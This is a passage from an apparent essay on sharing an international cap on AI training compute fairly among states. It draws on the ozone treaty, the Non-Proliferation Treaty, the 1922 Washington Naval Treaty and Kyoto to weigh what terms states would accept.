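If A thought the cap was worth only $25 billion, it would refuse all four. So whether A signs depends more on how seriously it takes the risk than on whether the treaty mentions past contributions. A also has a reason to play down the risk during the talks, since a government that admits it is frightened can't credibly threaten to walk away.

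### Fairness and what states will sign

None of this shows that A deserves 40 units. A tenant who floods the flat below might refuse to let a plumber in until the neighbours agree to pay half the bill. The neighbours may be wise to pay, because the water is still running, but that doesn't entitle the tenant to their money. Similarly, other countries might accept a large American share to get a cap at all, without agreeing that the share is fair. Neumayer made a similar point about emissions when he suggested that poor countries accept a compromise in return for a commitment to equal shares later.

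How well such a compromise works depends partly on whether the commitment has a date. The ozone treaty set a date for developing countries to stop producing CFCs, and they largely met it. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate about disarmament but set no deadline for finishing, and more than fifty years later they still have their weapons. If poorer countries accept small shares of compute for now, they would be safer with a treaty that specifies their share in, say, 2035 than with a promise to discuss it.

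Negotiators who give powerful states whatever they ask for risk losing other states, which sometimes stay out of treaties, or leave them, because they consider the terms unfair. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it calls discriminatory. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer parallel to a compute cap, because it capped the total tonnage of battleships and divided it into shares. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 3 that largely reflected the fleets they already had. Many Japanese officers regarded this as an insult. Japan demanded equality, didn't get it, and left the treaty system at the end of 1936. Its government had other reasons to rearm by then, but the unequal ratio helped those who wanted to leave.

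China might feel the same about a cap that preserved the American lead. Poorer countries have less power to wreck a cap because they hold little of the world's compute. They could still refuse inspections or host data centres for companies that wanted to avoid the limit, and this would matter more as better algorithms allowed smaller clusters to train dangerous models. An American government that wants the cap to last therefore has a selfish reason to care whether other countries find it fair.

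Both sides can see a treaty as unfair, as they did in the dispute over Kyoto. A treaty that openly punished the United States for building AI first might lose more American votes than one that set the same shares but explained them differently. The ozone fund avoided much of this trouble. Industrialised countries paid nearly all of it, but the treaty described the payments as help with the cost of switching to other chemicals, so no government had to admit fault.
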